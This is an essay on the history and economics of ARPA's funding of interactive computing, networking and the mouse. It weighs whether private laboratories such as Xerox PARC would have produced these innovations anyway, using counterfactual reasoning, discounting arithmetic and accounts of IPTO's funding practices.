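# Did military research funding produce the computing innovations of the 1960s and 1970s, or would private laboratories have produced them anyway?

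## The dispute and the laboratories it concerns

Interactive computing and computer networking took shape between about 1960 and the early 1980s, mostly in the United States. At the start, a computer typically filled a room and processed stacks of punched cards. By the early 1980s, people could buy a desktop computer with a mouse, and engineers had learned to link distant machines into the networks from which the Internet grew. The US Department of Defense paid for much of the early research, and private companies, notably Xerox and Apple, did much of the later work on personal computers. The dispute is over whether private laboratories would have produced the same things without the defence money and, if so, how much later.

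### Two accounts of the same inventions

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, gave a short version of the private-enterprise account on 18 May 1998. He said that no American industry was more creative or more competitive than personal computing, and that "all this happened without any government involvement". He was speaking in a dispute about regulation, which explains some of the tone. That day the Justice Department (1998) accused Microsoft of using anticompetitive practices to protect its monopoly in operating systems, and Microsoft (1998) replied with a warning against government intervention in a healthy industry. Gates later took a different position on research funding. At a Microsoft meeting with university faculty in July 2005, he spoke about the decline in government funding for computer science, which Taft (2005), in *Gates*, reported under a headline calling the lack of spending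 "kind of a crime".

Glenn Fong's *ARPA Does Windows*, first published in 2001, quotes the 1998 remark to rebut it and traces the origins of Microsoft Windows. Windows drew on Apple's Macintosh, which drew on the Alto, a machine that Xerox built at its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC). The Alto in turn drew on research at universities and at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). The armed services, NASA and above all the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) paid for that research.

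The argument about the Internet is similar, and it intensified during the 2012 presidential campaign, after Barack Obama said that government research had created the Internet. Gordon Crovitz (2012), a former publisher of the Wall Street Journal, called this an urban legend in *Who Really Invented the Internet?*, a column the newspaper ran on 23 July. He argued that an internet, in the engineers' sense, connects two or more separate networks, whereas ARPA's network, the ARPANET, was only one. He took this point from a 2004 email by Robert Taylor, who ran ARPA's computing programme in the late 1960s. Crovitz said that the people who needed to connect networks were at Xerox PARC, where Taylor later worked and where Robert Metcalfe helped to invent Ethernet, a way of linking computers. In 1973 Metcalfe told a colleague, John Shoch, that PARC's problem was more pressing than ARPA's because PARC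 had more networks. Shoch remembered ARPA's people as being slowed down by contracts and administrators. Crovitz gave Xerox "full credit" and called the government's part modest.

Crovitz also borrowed a complaint that TCP/IP, the published rules that separate networks use to exchange data, had languished under government control for 30 years until companies took it up. The reposted text of the column credits the complaint to a blogger, Brian Carnell. Physics Today's *Columnist* (2012), which quoted the column on the day it appeared, attributes it to the economist Tyler Cowen. Thirty years is too long, since the detailed design of TCP/IP dates from 1974 and the government's last piece of the network closed in 1995.

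Crovitz had relied on *Dealers of Lightning*, a history of PARC by the journalist Michael Hiltzik, who replied in the Los Angeles Times within hours. In *So, who really did invent the Internet?*, Hiltzik (2012) wrote that the book supports the opposite conclusion. He said that ARPA's support for its network had been total, that Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn had developed TCP/IP on a government contract, and that Metcalfe's inspiration for Ethernet was ALOHANet, an ARPA-funded project at the University of Hawaii. He added, a little too confidently, that his friend Taylor would endorse the ARPANET as the Internet's forerunner. On a mailing list for Internet history, however, Ian Peter shared a statement by Taylor, which is preserved in a message from Ofer Inbar (2012), *FYI*. Taylor said that the first internet was created at PARC in about 1975, when the laboratory connected its Ethernet to the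 ARPANET. The statement helps Crovitz less than it might seem to, because one of those two networks was ARPA's.

Cerf also replied, in an interview with the news site CNET. The Loop's *Vint Cerf sets the record straight on the government's role* (2012) reprinted his remarks that federal agencies had underwritten and pioneered the Internet. He said that companies joined in about 1984 or 1985, some twelve years into the programme, and that "none of this would have happened without this research support". The Benton Institute's *Who Really, Really Invented the Internet?*, a summary of the same interview, lists Ethernet, the Alto and PARC's own scheme for connecting networks among the Xerox work Cerf praised, though he added that the scheme linked networks of a single kind and did not scale well. Cerf and Stephen Wolff's reply in the Journal itself, *The Birth of the Internet From Two Present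 at Creation*, was more conciliatory and described several decades of joint work by government, universities and companies. Wolff had directed the network of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the civilian agency that took over from ARPA as the Internet's main public backer.

Richard John, a historian of communications at Columbia University, criticized Crovitz's view as anachronistic in *Did the government invent the Internet?* He thought it was defensible only if "the Internet" meant the applications that became popular after 1995. ARPA's engineers had been trying to link different kinds of computers since 1969 and showed their network to the public in 1972, though nobody then foresaw a commercial Internet. Marc Weber (2012), in *Who invented which Internet?*, went further and called the question of who invented the Internet a trick question, because the word has several meanings and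 people in the dispute had used most of them.

Several of the replies also move from a documented claim, that ARPA paid for the ARPANET and TCP/IP, to a larger, counterfactual one, that nobody else would have. Cerf, Hiltzik and Michael Moyer all made the larger claim. Moyer wrote in Scientific American's *Yes, Government Researchers Really Did Invent the Internet* that no private company could have managed such a project, because of the scale and length of the work. Hiltzik argued that business saw no profit in it and that the telephone company AT&T fought the ARPANET "tooth and nail". Neither had room in a short column to demonstrate the claim. The historian Thomas Hughes, whom John quotes, was more careful. He called government funding critical to the ARPANET but left it as a "perplexing question" whether such revolutions need government funding.

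### The organisations

The Department of Defense founded ARPA in 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite. The agency, which became DARPA in 1972, has paid for weapons work, such as missile defence and the M-16 rifle, and for general technology that might later have a military use. Its computing office, the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), opened in 1962 under J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). IPTO started with $7 million a year, which by Fong's account was more than the rest of the government spent on computer research. Most of the money went to universities.

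IPTO paid contractors, including private firms, to do its research. Cerf (2012) reminded the mailing list in *infrastructure history* that ARPA and the NSF were funding agencies with strong technical leadership, not laboratories. One of the contractors was Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), a small company in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In the summer of 1968, BBN received ARPA's request for bids to link computers at different sites. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the engineer Severo Ornstein took the request home and told his boss a day or two later that BBN could probably build the system, but that he could not see why anyone would want it.

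SRI, in Menlo Park, California, did contract research for government and business clients. Douglas Engelbart worked there from 1957 to 1975 and led the group that built NLS, the oN-Line System, in which people used a screen, keyboard and mouse to write and organise documents held on a shared computer. RAND, in Santa Monica, was a non-profit research corporation that worked mainly for the US Air Force. Its part in this history is engineer Paul Baran's work on communications networks that could survive a nuclear attack.

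Xerox opened PARC in 1970. The company made its money from photocopiers and wanted to establish itself in the "paperless" office that might one day make them unnecessary. PARC hired many researchers whom ARPA had supported, and Taylor ran the largest part of its computing work. PARC completed the Alto in 1973. Each machine cost more than $16,000 to build, and Xerox made nearly two thousand of them for its own use and for government and universities, but it never turned the design into a commercial success.

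AT&T and IBM matter here mostly because they might have developed interactive computing and data networks without ARPA, since both had the money and the engineers. AT&T had a near-monopoly on American telephone service, owned the long-distance lines that any national computer network would have to use, and ran Bell Laboratories, perhaps the strongest industrial research laboratory in the world. IBM dominated the market for large computers.

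### Three technologies

Time-sharing lets many people use one computer at once. Under the older method, a user handed in a program on punched cards and came back later for the printout, so a misplaced comma could delay the work by a day. In a time-sharing system, each user sits at a terminal, and the computer runs each person's program for a fraction of a second before moving to the next. People type and think slowly by comparison, so each user seems to have the machine to themselves. From 1963, IPTO funded one such system, Project Genie, at the University of California, Berkeley. Time-sharing was limited because everyone still shared one processor, and the Alto was an attempt to overcome that limit by giving each person a whole computer.

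Packet switching lets many computers share a line. A telephone call in the 1960s reserved a circuit from end to end for as long as it lasted. That suits conversation, but computers send data in bursts with long silences between them, so a reserved line would stand idle most of the time. In a packet-switched network, the sending computer cuts its message into small blocks and labels each one with its destination. Switching computers along the way read the address and pass the block on over whichever line is free, and the receiving computer puts the blocks back in order. Wikipedia's *History of the Internet* credits the idea independently to Baran, in the early 1960s, and Donald Davies of Britain's National Physical Laboratory, in 1965. Packet switching carries data across a single network, and TCP/IP, which came later, made it possible to pass packets between networks of different design.

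A graphical interface lets the user point at things on the screen instead of typing commands, at least in part. Most screens around 1970 could show only ready-made characters in one typeface, usually in green. The Alto's screen had about half a million dots that the computer could switch on or off individually, so it could draw text the same way it drew pictures. This let programmers draw overlapping windows, change typefaces and show a page much as it would look in print. The user moved a pointer with the mouse and picked from menus on the screen. When Apple's engineers saw the Alto in 1979, they redesigned the computer they were working on, the Lisa, around the same approach, and the Macintosh followed from it.

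### A timeline, with who paid

The last column gives the source of the money, which was often not the inventor's employer.

| Year | Event | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | The Department of Defense founds ARPA | US government |
| Early 1960s | Baran, at RAND, proposes a network that carries data in small blocks | US Air Force |
| 1962 | IPTO opens, with Licklider as director | ARPA |
| 1962 | Ivan Sutherland, at MIT, develops Sketchpad, a program for drawing directly on a screen | US Army, Navy and Air Force |
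| 1964 | Engelbart's group at SRI makes the first mouse | The group's backers: Air Force, NASA and ARPA |
| 1965 | Davies conceives packet switching | British government |
| 1968 | Engelbart demonstrates NLS in public | ARPA and NASA |
| 1969 | The ARPANET begins operating, on equipment from BBN | ARPA |
| 1970 | Xerox opens PARC | Xerox |
| 1973 | PARC completes the Alto | Xerox |
| 1974 | Cerf's group at Stanford works out the detailed design of TCP/IP | ARPA |
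| 1981 | Xerox puts the Star, a commercial successor to the Alto, on sale | Xerox |
| 1984 | Apple launches the Macintosh | Apple |

Governments paid for everything in the table before 1970, and companies paid for most of what came after, so both sides can cite the same chronology as evidence. The table is also biased because it lists only the inventions in dispute, leaving out research that AT&T, IBM and others did on their own that led to other results or to none.

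### Why people still argue about it

The dispute is heated because people use this history to argue about the role of government. Crovitz complained that advocates cite the Internet "to justify big government". On the other side, Community Networks' *Why "Who Invented the Internet" Matters* used the episode to argue against laws in 19 states that restrict local authorities from building infrastructure such as broadband networks, a cause only loosely connected to ARPA. Economists, most prominently Mariana Mazzucato, have drawn on the same events for general theories of the state's role in innovation, and her critics have used them to respond.

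The question entered a budget debate in 2025, when the Trump administration proposed cutting the NSF's budget by more than half and defenders of the agency cited the ARPANET. *Federal Research Investment and Innovation in Information Technology*, an article in the magazine of the main professional society for computing, says the Internet "would simply not exist" without sustained federal commitment. The article also repeats the story that ARPA built its network to withstand an attack. Taylor denied that, and it was Baran, at RAND, who worked on how a network could survive one.

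The computer scientist Elizabeth Mynatt, interviewed in Communications of the ACM's *Federal Funding Supports the Flow of Innovation*, described a long-standing "myth in Congress" that companies started in garages prove computing doesn't need government support. Mynatt co-chaired a National Academies study, published in 2020, that assembled more than 800 examples of ideas passing between university research, industrial research and products. The examples are good evidence that today's products can be traced partly to public research, but weaker evidence about what companies would have done without the university work. Mynatt also has a stake in the answer, as dean of a computing college in a field that, by Mynatt's figure, gets around 80 per cent of its basic research funding from the NSF.

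But Mynatt was addressing the practical question of what a government loses by withdrawing from computing research. If companies would have done ARPA's work anyway, it loses little except perhaps some time. That is easier to believe now than it was in 1962, because technology companies spend enormous sums on artificial intelligence. Mynatt answered that spending on AI will not cover the research that medicine, farming or transport draws on, and that no company would have paid for much of the work on technology for disabled people.

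## Stating the question so that evidence can answer it

Two people can agree on every fact in the history and still disagree about whether companies would have done ARPA's work anyway, because the question leaves four things open: which innovation they mean, which funding they imagine removing, what they imagine replacing it, and how close a substitute must come to count as the same result. The computer mouse, which came from a group funded by the Air Force, NASA and ARPA, is a good example.

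### Four choices, tried on the mouse

"The mouse" can mean the device alone, which a person rolls across a desk to move a mark on a screen, or the way of working that made the device useful. The science writer Matt Ridley (2020) compares the mouse with a stone hand axe of the same size and shape. One person made the axe from one substance, whereas the mouse combines "ideas that occurred to different people at different times". If the question is only about the device, somebody else could plausibly have made it, since the German company Telefunken had its own rolling-ball mouse by 1968. But a mouse is no use on a machine that reads punched cards. It needs a screen that responds at once and software that displays something to point at, and these were the expensive parts.

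The answer also depends on which funding is removed. If only ARPA's money disappears, the Air Force and NASA still fund Engelbart, and the mouse probably appears at about the same time. If all military money disappears, NASA remains because it is a civilian agency, and the project's survival depends on how much of the funding NASA had provided. If all public money disappears, SRI has to find a commercial client for research with no product in prospect.

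This choice is harder for networks because the government would have affected them even without funding research. According to Technics History's *The Backbone* (2018), the Internet rests on a global communications network about a century older than itself. In the United States, a company needed permission from the Federal Communications Commission to start a new network, as the law professor Andrew Morriss points out in *Does the Internet Prove the Need for Government Investment?* (1998), written for FEE, a free-market foundation. So someone who imagines the 1960s without ARPA still has to decide whether to assume the same regulation.

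We must then specify what would have replaced military funding. If the National Science Foundation had received ARPA's computing budget and paid for much the same work, the public money mattered but its military source did not. The government could instead have returned the money to taxpayers. IPTO's starting budget came to about four cents a year for each American, and nobody would have spent that on developing pointing devices. What the researchers would have done matters more than where the money would have gone, because they could have kept working without their grants. Some would have gone to companies and continued with related problems, and others would have worked on whatever their employer sold. Morriss is sure that the pioneers of networking were keen enough to find other money, but he gives no example of a funder who was ready to provide it.

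The last choice is what to count as success. Ridley separates invention (coming up with a new device) from innovation (making it practical, affordable and available), and he thinks innovation is often more work. The idea for the mouse dates from 1964 and a working system from 1968. Xerox put a mouse on the market with the Star in 1981, and Apple brought it to a wider public in 1984. Who paid SRI matters most if success means having the idea, but explaining mass use also requires accounting for twenty more years of work, most of them funded by companies.

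Open public standards, rules that anyone may use and no company owns, are central to the history of the Internet, though they hardly figure in that of the mouse. Kling (2000), in *Virtual History of the Internet*, imagined a history in which the online service AOL decides in 1993 to keep its customers away from the World Wide Web. Its rivals do the same, and by 1997 the country has eleven national online services, none of which offers Internet content. Businesses use the Internet mainly to trade with one another, and the public Web consists largely of pornography, gambling and pirated software. The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence of what companies would have done, but readers have to decide whether a world with an Internet that most families never use counts as having produced the Internet anyway.

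Depending on these choices, the claim that the mouse would have come about without public money can mean two things. It can mean that if ARPA had stayed out of computing and every other backer had carried on, somebody would have built a hand-held pointing device by 1973, which is close to certain. It can also mean that if no public body had paid for computing research, and taxes had been a little lower, people could still have bought a computer with a mouse and a graphical interface in 1984. This second version is much harder to believe, though nobody has shown it to be false.

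### What the main parties claim

The best-known case for the state is Mazzucato's *The Entrepreneurial State* (2011), a pamphlet for the British think tank Demos that later became a book. Mazzucato wrote it to oppose the spending cuts of the time. She argues that governments pay for the most uncertain phase of research, which companies avoid because they are too averse to risk, and that companies enter once the worst of the risk is over. Her examples include the computer industry, the Internet and biotechnology, none of which, she writes, "would have occurred without the leading role of the state".

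Taken literally, the claim that there would be no Internet without government funding, with no date attached, means that companies would never have built one. No evidence could establish that. A more reasonable version is that companies would have taken decades longer if the US government had not paid for the risky early stages. Mazzucato (2015) acknowledges that governments also back failures, such as the supersonic airliner Concorde. This makes the picture of a risk-taking state more believable, but it isn't evidence of what companies would have done without the state. In a profile from the IMF, Mazzucato answers critics by saying that they ignore the record of governments at the early stages. That record can establish who took the risks, but not whether anyone else would have taken them.

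That gap is the main target of Mingardi (2015), in *A Critique of Mazzucato's Entrepreneurial State*. Alberto Mingardi, who runs a free-market institute in Milan, notes that public spending in Western democracies rose from around 10 per cent of national income to more than 40 per cent during the twentieth century. He says it would be surprising if none of that money had been connected to a successful invention. He took the point further with the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey in *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (McCloskey and Mingardi, 2020), which attributes modern wealth to human ingenuity rather than state direction. A review from AIER, the institute that published the book, quotes them as saying that a state this large will always offer "cherry-picked examples of Good State Action". According to Yerger (2024), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State-Guided Innovation*, the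 book's key criticism is that Mazzucato ignores "private substitutes as counterfactuals".

The objection is sound but narrower than it looks, because it establishes only that the history does not show public money was necessary. It does not establish that private substitutes were ready, and McCloskey and Mingardi would need separate evidence for that. Mingardi relies on the economic historian Price Fishback, who wrote that the military's role in the early Internet was sufficient but that "arguably it was not necessary". Even "sufficient" may be too generous. Morriss points out that the French, German, British and Japanese governments all paid for network research in the same period without producing anything like the Internet, and that other networking projects at the Defense Department failed. Mingardi's facts about the Internet are also questionable. He says Cisco developed a router for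 the ARPANET, but that network had been running for fifteen years when Cisco was founded.

Much of Mingardi's article is about a separate question, whether the government meant to create the Internet. He says it did not, and that the commercial Internet was a lucky by-product of defence spending. He may well be right, which would damage Mazzucato's larger thesis that states can choose a direction and steer towards it. But a by-product can depend entirely on what produced it. Even if the Pentagon paid for a network with no thought of online shopping, online shopping might have arrived much later without the Pentagon.

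Yerger's case studies have the same limitation. He criticises what he calls the Supply-Chain Fallacy, the belief that every link in a chain of events was necessary to the result. His example is the touch screen. A British defence laboratory made an early one in the 1960s, a researcher at the University of Kentucky made a pressure-sensitive one in the 1970s, and a doctoral student at the University of Delaware developed the finger gestures that Apple later bought. Public money supported all of this work, but Yerger classes the touch screen as a private achievement because no agency was directing it. He classes the satellite navigation system GPS as a public one because the Navy needed to know where its submarines were and funded the work until it could. The contrast is useful, and his concession on GPS is notable because he is a critic of Mazzucato. But Yerger sorts the two cases by purpose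 and does not ask how long either technology would have taken without public money.

Teschler (2021), in *No worries*, reports Ridley's view that even without the ARPANET it is "inconceivable" that no general means of connecting computers would have emerged by the end of the twentieth century. This is a proper counterfactual claim, because Ridley specifies what to remove, what should appear and by when. It is also a cautious one, since he allows private firms some thirty years from the ARPANET's opening in 1969 and requires only a general means of connecting computers, which is less than an open standard. Teschler's own candidate for the substitute is the system through which nearly 12,000 American companies were exchanging orders and invoices by 1991, mostly over ordinary telephone lines. He thinks e-mail could have been added to that traffic. He may be right, but Ford, General Motors and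 Sears had required their suppliers to join, and a system for exchanging business documents falls well short of an open network on which anyone can build what they like.

Ridley also suggests that the Internet might have come ten years sooner without a government network that banned commercial use until 1989. James Delingpole, writing about an earlier Ridley book in the Spectator, stated this as fact, calling government "responsible for postponing the internet". The ban applied to the government's own network, so it doesn't explain why private networks, which were free to carry commercial traffic, failed to take over. Morriss's explanation is that regulators and established telephone and telegraph companies held them back. If so, avoiding the delay would have required a different telephone policy, which closing ARPA would not have brought about.

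It is less clear how confident Ridley can be. In a passage from *How Innovation Works*, reprinted by the free-market blog Cafe Hayek (2020), he writes of the wartime computer that what would have happened without the war "is hard to discern", then in the next sentence that electronic, digital, programmable, general-purpose machines would "undoubtedly" have existed by 1945. His case for search engines in the Oxford lecture is stronger, since several existed before Google and we would plainly have them even if its founders had never met. He also admits that hardly anyone in the late 1980s foresaw search engines, and that innovation looks obvious only in hindsight. An audience member asked whether the apparent inevitability was an illusion of hindsight. Ridley's connection had failed by then, but the host, the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, thought there was a good deal of truth in the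 suggestion.

José Luis Ricón, an independent writer on science policy, thinks in Nintil's *Thoughts on Mariana Mazzucato's Entrepreneurial State* that we would have reached the Internet without ARPA, but that the ARPANET "got us there faster than otherwise". He gives no figure for how much faster. He also distinguishes contributing to something from being necessary to it. Apple, for example, once had money from a bank with a government guarantee but would probably have survived without it, whereas SpaceX relied on a NASA programme at a point when it mattered a great deal.

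Settling the dispute requires an estimate of how many years earlier the Internet arrived because of ARPA. The number may be large or small, or negative if ARPA delayed it. Ridley and Ricón agree that the Internet was coming anyway, but disagree about whether ARPA sped it up or slowed it down. The reasonable version of Mazzucato's claim is that ARPA sped it up by decades.

### What a few years are worth

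If an innovation would have come later without public money, whether that money was wasted depends on how long the delay would have been and on how much people prefer benefits now to benefits later.

Suppose that a network brings the same benefit, B, every year for ever, and that people discount the future at a rate r, so that a benefit due in a year's time is worth 1/(1+r) of the same benefit today. The whole stream of benefits is then worth B/r. If the network arrives d years late, every benefit in the stream comes d years later, and the value falls to B/r divided by (1+r)^d. Whoever prevents the delay secures the difference. As a share of the total, that is

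1 − 1/(1+r)^d

The benefit B has dropped out, so the share depends only on the discount rate and the delay.

| Discount rate | 5 years earlier | 10 years earlier | 20 years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent | 14% | 26% | 45% |
| 5 per cent | 22% | 39% | 62% |
| 7 per cent | 29% | 49% | 74% |

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured d for the Internet and its benefits have not been constant. Still, a person can believe the Internet was inevitable and think ARPA's money was well spent, because at a discount rate of 5 per cent, bringing it forward by ten years would have secured well over a third of its total present value.

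Ridley could be right that a private network was bound to come by 2000, and ARPA could still deserve credit for most of the network's value or for less than a quarter of it, depending on the comparison. If a private network had appeared in 2000 and the right comparison is with the ARPANET of 1969, the delay is 31 years and ARPA's share is 78 per cent. If the right comparison is with the commercial Internet of about 1995, the delay is five years and the share is 22 per cent. By the same formula, if the government's network did put the Internet back by ten years, it destroyed 39 per cent of what an earlier Internet would have been worth.

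The share of the benefits that acceleration secures depends on how those benefits grow. If they grow from the day the network opens, because users need time to learn what it is for, a delay postpones them all equally and the share stays the same. If they grow with the calendar, because computers get cheaper every year whether or not anyone has connected them, a late network starts at a higher level and misses only the early years, when the benefits would have been smallest. With benefits growing this second way at 3 per cent a year and a discount rate of 5 per cent, ten years of acceleration secures between 17 and 18 per cent instead of 39. The second case probably fits networks better, because there were few computers to connect in 1969 and almost nobody had one at home.

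The formula measures only the gain, which has to be weighed against the cost of the research and the value of whatever else the same money and engineers would have produced. The economist Peter Klein bases his argument against crediting the government on this second, unseen cost.

### Rules from the study of history

Historians and social scientists have argued for decades about how to discuss events that did not happen. The most famous attempt to quantify one is Robert Fogel's *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964). Fogel tested earlier historians' claim that railways were indispensable to the American economy by asking how much more it would have cost to move the farm produce of 1890 by river, canal and wagon. He also worked out where people could have dug more canals if they had no railways. The extra cost came to less than 3 per cent of national product, or about a year's economic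 growth at the time, so by his figures railways were very useful but not indispensable.

Two parts of Fogel's method apply to ARPA. He measured how much the railway mattered rather than asking whether it was "indispensable", and he compared it with the best available substitute instead of with nothing. The comparison is harder for ARPA because Fogel could look up canal rates for 1890, but there is no record of the price of sending a message over a network that AT&T never built.

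The philosopher Jon Elster raised a deeper difficulty in *Logic and Society* (1978). To say what would have replaced the railway, Fogel needed a theory of how inventions come about. But a theory good enough to predict the substitute might also predict that somebody was bound to invent the railway, and then the imagined world without it would contradict the theory. The same problem arises with ARPA. In 1958 the Soviet Union had just launched a satellite, and the United States was ready to spend heavily on research. Anyone who imagines the United States without ARPA has to explain why the country would not have set up something similar the following year.

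Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin drew up six criteria for judging such arguments in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), a collection they edited. A good counterfactual should:

- state clearly what changes and what is supposed to follow;
- rest on assumptions that are consistent with one another and with the change;
- alter as little of the known history as possible;
- fit well-established theory;
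- fit well-established statistical patterns;
- imply something that people can check elsewhere.

Most of the newspaper argument of 2012 fails because the writers never said what they were removing from history. A subtler mistake is inconsistency. If we suppose that Congress refuses to let the Pentagon pay for computing research because it thinks research is a job for business, we cannot also assume that the same Congress gives the money to the National Science Foundation. A counterfactual should also change as little as possible, so it is better to imagine an ARPA director deciding in 1962 that computers are not the agency's concern than to imagine that the Cold War never happened. Kling's essay does well here, since each of its stories changes one decision that somebody might really have made. In one, the directors of university computer centres insist in 1970 on keeping control of the ARPANET's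 routing inside their own mainframes, and a decentralised Internet never develops. But Kling cannot give any reason to think the rest of the story would have followed.

The most useful requirement for the ARPA question is that a claim imply something that can be checked elsewhere. Nobody can rerun the 1960s without ARPA, but if companies were close to producing the same innovations, there should be evidence of it in company archives, in other countries and in other industries.

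### Telling the two cases apart

A piece of evidence helps to settle a dispute only if it is more likely under one account than under the other. A reader might start out giving even odds to the view that private firms were close behind ARPA and the view that they were far behind. The reader then learns that ARPA paid for nearly all the leading projects. If this was 90 per cent likely with firms far behind and 80 per cent likely with firms close, the probability that they were far behind rises only from 50 per cent to 53. Suppose the reader instead learns that a company with the money, the engineers and a clear opportunity turned a project down. If that was 70 per cent likely with firms far behind and 20 per cent likely with firms close, the probability rises from 50 per cent to 78. These numbers are invented, but a refusal of this kind is in fact stronger evidence than ARPA's share of the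 funding.

| Kind of evidence | If firms were close behind | If firms were far behind | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | ARPA's name is on most leading projects | ARPA's name is on most leading projects | ARPA had most of the money in either case |
| Where the people came from | Company laboratories train their own researchers, who reach similar designs | Company laboratories make progress after hiring people from ARPA projects | Firms hire the best people available, and ARPA may have got to them first |
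| What companies did when they had the chance | They start projects, invest their own money and persist | They decline, or start and then stop | Regulation, or the hope that ARPA would pay, can also explain a refusal |
| Similar inventions made elsewhere | Several appear within a few years, on private money | Few appear, or they come late, or other governments pay for them | Inventors read one another's work, so few cases are fully independent |
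| What economists have measured | Private research shrinks when public money arrives and recovers when it leaves | Private research holds steady or grows alongside public money | Averages over many industries may not fit computing in the 1960s |

The first row of the table accounts for much of the confusion. People who defend ARPA cite a long and accurate list of projects it paid for. But according to Fong, IPTO alone spent more on computer research than the rest of the government combined. When one funder supports most of the leading people in a field, few private rivals will be visible, whether because companies had no interest or because they had some interest but no one left to hire. Morriss believes the second explanation, arguing that IPTO could recruit whichever private researchers its director wanted and that this slowed the companies down.

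This is as much a problem for ARPA's critics as for its defenders. McCloskey and Mingardi can fairly complain that nobody has ruled out private substitutes, but the absence of visible substitutes is not evidence that ARPA displaced them. Anyone who claims that private research would have flourished if ARPA had left it alone can explain away any lack of evidence. That is a good reason not to trust the claim until someone names the researchers who moved, the company they left and the project that stopped.

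ARPA's influence also weakens some of the evidence that seems to favour private laboratories. Xerox PARC built the Alto with private money, but it drew on people whom ARPA had supported, so its success is also consistent with firms having been far behind until ARPA trained their staff. Clearer evidence has to come from people whom ARPA's money did not reach, such as engineers abroad or companies that worked on the same problems before 1962, and from decisions that companies made for themselves, knowing the costs and having no promise that the government would pay.

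## Identifying what ARPA's computing office supplied

ARPA's money mattered only if its computing office, IPTO, gave researchers something they could not have got from a company or another agency. That could have been the amount of money, but IPTO also offered quick decisions, long contracts and directors who knew which problems they wanted solved. Time-sharing is the best case for judging how much these things mattered, because other public funders and several companies were working on it too.

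### How a laboratory got the money

IPTO grew out of the Kennedy administration's demand for better command and control, the systems through which commanders find out what is happening and send orders. ARPA's director, Jack Ruina, brought in Licklider in October 1962. In Aspray and Norberg's *J. C. R. Licklider Interview* (1988), Licklider recalled arguing that command and control was really a problem of people working with computers, and that nobody could direct a battle while writing a program. Ruina agreed and then mostly left him alone, which Licklider called "a kind of benign neglect", because missile defence took up far more of Ruina's time.

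Projects usually began with an unsolicited proposal or a visit from IPTO's director. No panel of outside scientists reviewed them. According to the National Research Council's *The Organization of Federal Support* (1999), a chapter of *Funding a Revolution*, a programme manager who liked an idea normally had to convince only the head of IPTO and the head of ARPA. Taylor, who ran IPTO from 1966, said in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Robert (Bob) W. Taylor* (2008) that "the only person I had to convince was my boss", the head of ARPA. ARPA then sent an order to another office, often the Office of Naval Research (ONR) or its Air Force counterpart, whose staff drew up the contract and pressed the laboratory for progress reports. Licklider believed that one project had gone from concept to contract in two weeks.

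Most people who asked Licklider for money got none. He passed them to a charming colonel on his staff, who found something worth pursuing in perhaps one visitor out of thirty or forty. Licklider planned to support about ten laboratories. He reckoned that a laboratory needed at least $300,000 to buy a computer and keep it running, and he planned to give one of them well over a million dollars. He wanted to commit the money for three years at a time, partly because he did not expect to stay long and hoped to start work that would be hard to stop. Graduate students could count on support until they finished their doctorates.

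Each director helped choose the next, which kept the programme's direction consistent for a decade. Licklider picked Sutherland in 1964, although Sutherland was only a second lieutenant and ARPA had to make sure no colonel would report to him. Sutherland put more money into graphics. Taylor, who came from NASA, added networks. Lawrence Roberts, a computer scientist from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, took over from Taylor at the end of the 1960s.

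The National Research Council praises IPTO's "light touch", and the laboratories it funded escaped most of the paperwork of a normal defence contract. But they were free mainly to work on problems that the director already cared about. Licklider told MIT what themes he wanted in its first proposal, and he practically wrote some other proposals himself when good researchers would not include milestones. *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO* (Kita, 2003) found that eight of the first nine organisations IPTO funded in 1963 did work related to time-sharing. Engelbart had asked for a local computer, but Licklider had him connect to a time-shared machine in another city, which made his first year unproductive.

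IPTO also used its position to recruit Roberts. Taylor wanted him to run the network project, but Roberts kept refusing. Taylor remembered that ARPA paid for about 51 per cent of Lincoln Laboratory, and he had ARPA's director telephone the head of the laboratory. Roberts took the job a few weeks later. He described the same call in the Charles Babbage Institute's *An Interview with Lawrence G. Roberts* (1989), but added that he had also begun to worry that his research was not reaching anybody.

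IPTO tried to spread the results of the work it funded. Licklider started yearly meetings at which the funded laboratories presented and argued about their work, and Taylor added separate meetings for graduate students, without their professors. Licklider also held meetings, monthly for a time, with officials who funded computing elsewhere in government. Software was harder to share than ideas. Roberts had written his for the TX-2, the only machine of its kind, so nobody else could run it. He thought his group was about twenty years ahead of anything people would use. IBM was still selling computers that could not do time-sharing.

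### The budget in proportion

The sources disagree a little about IPTO's starting budget. Fong puts it at $7 million and says it more than quadrupled over the next eight years, which implies more than $28 million by about 1970. Licklider remembered about $14 million in all, with $7 million or $9 million already promised to the System Development Corporation (SDC), a non-profit company that wrote software for air defence. Fong's figure may be what Licklider had left to spend, but that is a guess. The National Research Council puts the budget at $15 million in 1965, which fits either account.

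The National Research Council's *Federal Support for Research Infrastructure* (1999), another chapter of the same history, reports that IPTO was outspending all other federal agencies combined on computer science within two years, whereas Fong says it did so from the start. IPTO's budget was still a small part of what the military spent on computers. SAGE, the Air Force's network of radar stations and computers for directing air defence, had cost at least $8 billion by its completion in 1963, more than five hundred times IPTO's 1965 budget.

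Comparing IPTO with companies is harder, because much of the companies' research money was public too. In 1963 the government paid for 35 per cent of IBM's research and development in computing, 40 per cent of Control Data's and half of Burroughs's, while Honeywell and RCA paid for most of their own. IBM's work in 1963 therefore doesn't by itself show what private firms would have done without public money.

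Companies also spent most of their budgets on development, the work of turning a known idea into a product. In 1979, the makers of office and computing equipment spent $3.2 billion on research and development. The government supplied 8 per cent of that total, but 37 per cent of the $451 million that went to research. So it can be true both that industry far outspent the government and that research relied heavily on government money.

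### How much of computer science IPTO created

The number of university departments of computer science or computer engineering awarding doctorates in the United States and Canada rose from six in 1965 to 56 in 1975. Fong calls IPTO's grants essential to the first graduate programmes, and names those at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley, Utah and Carnegie Mellon.

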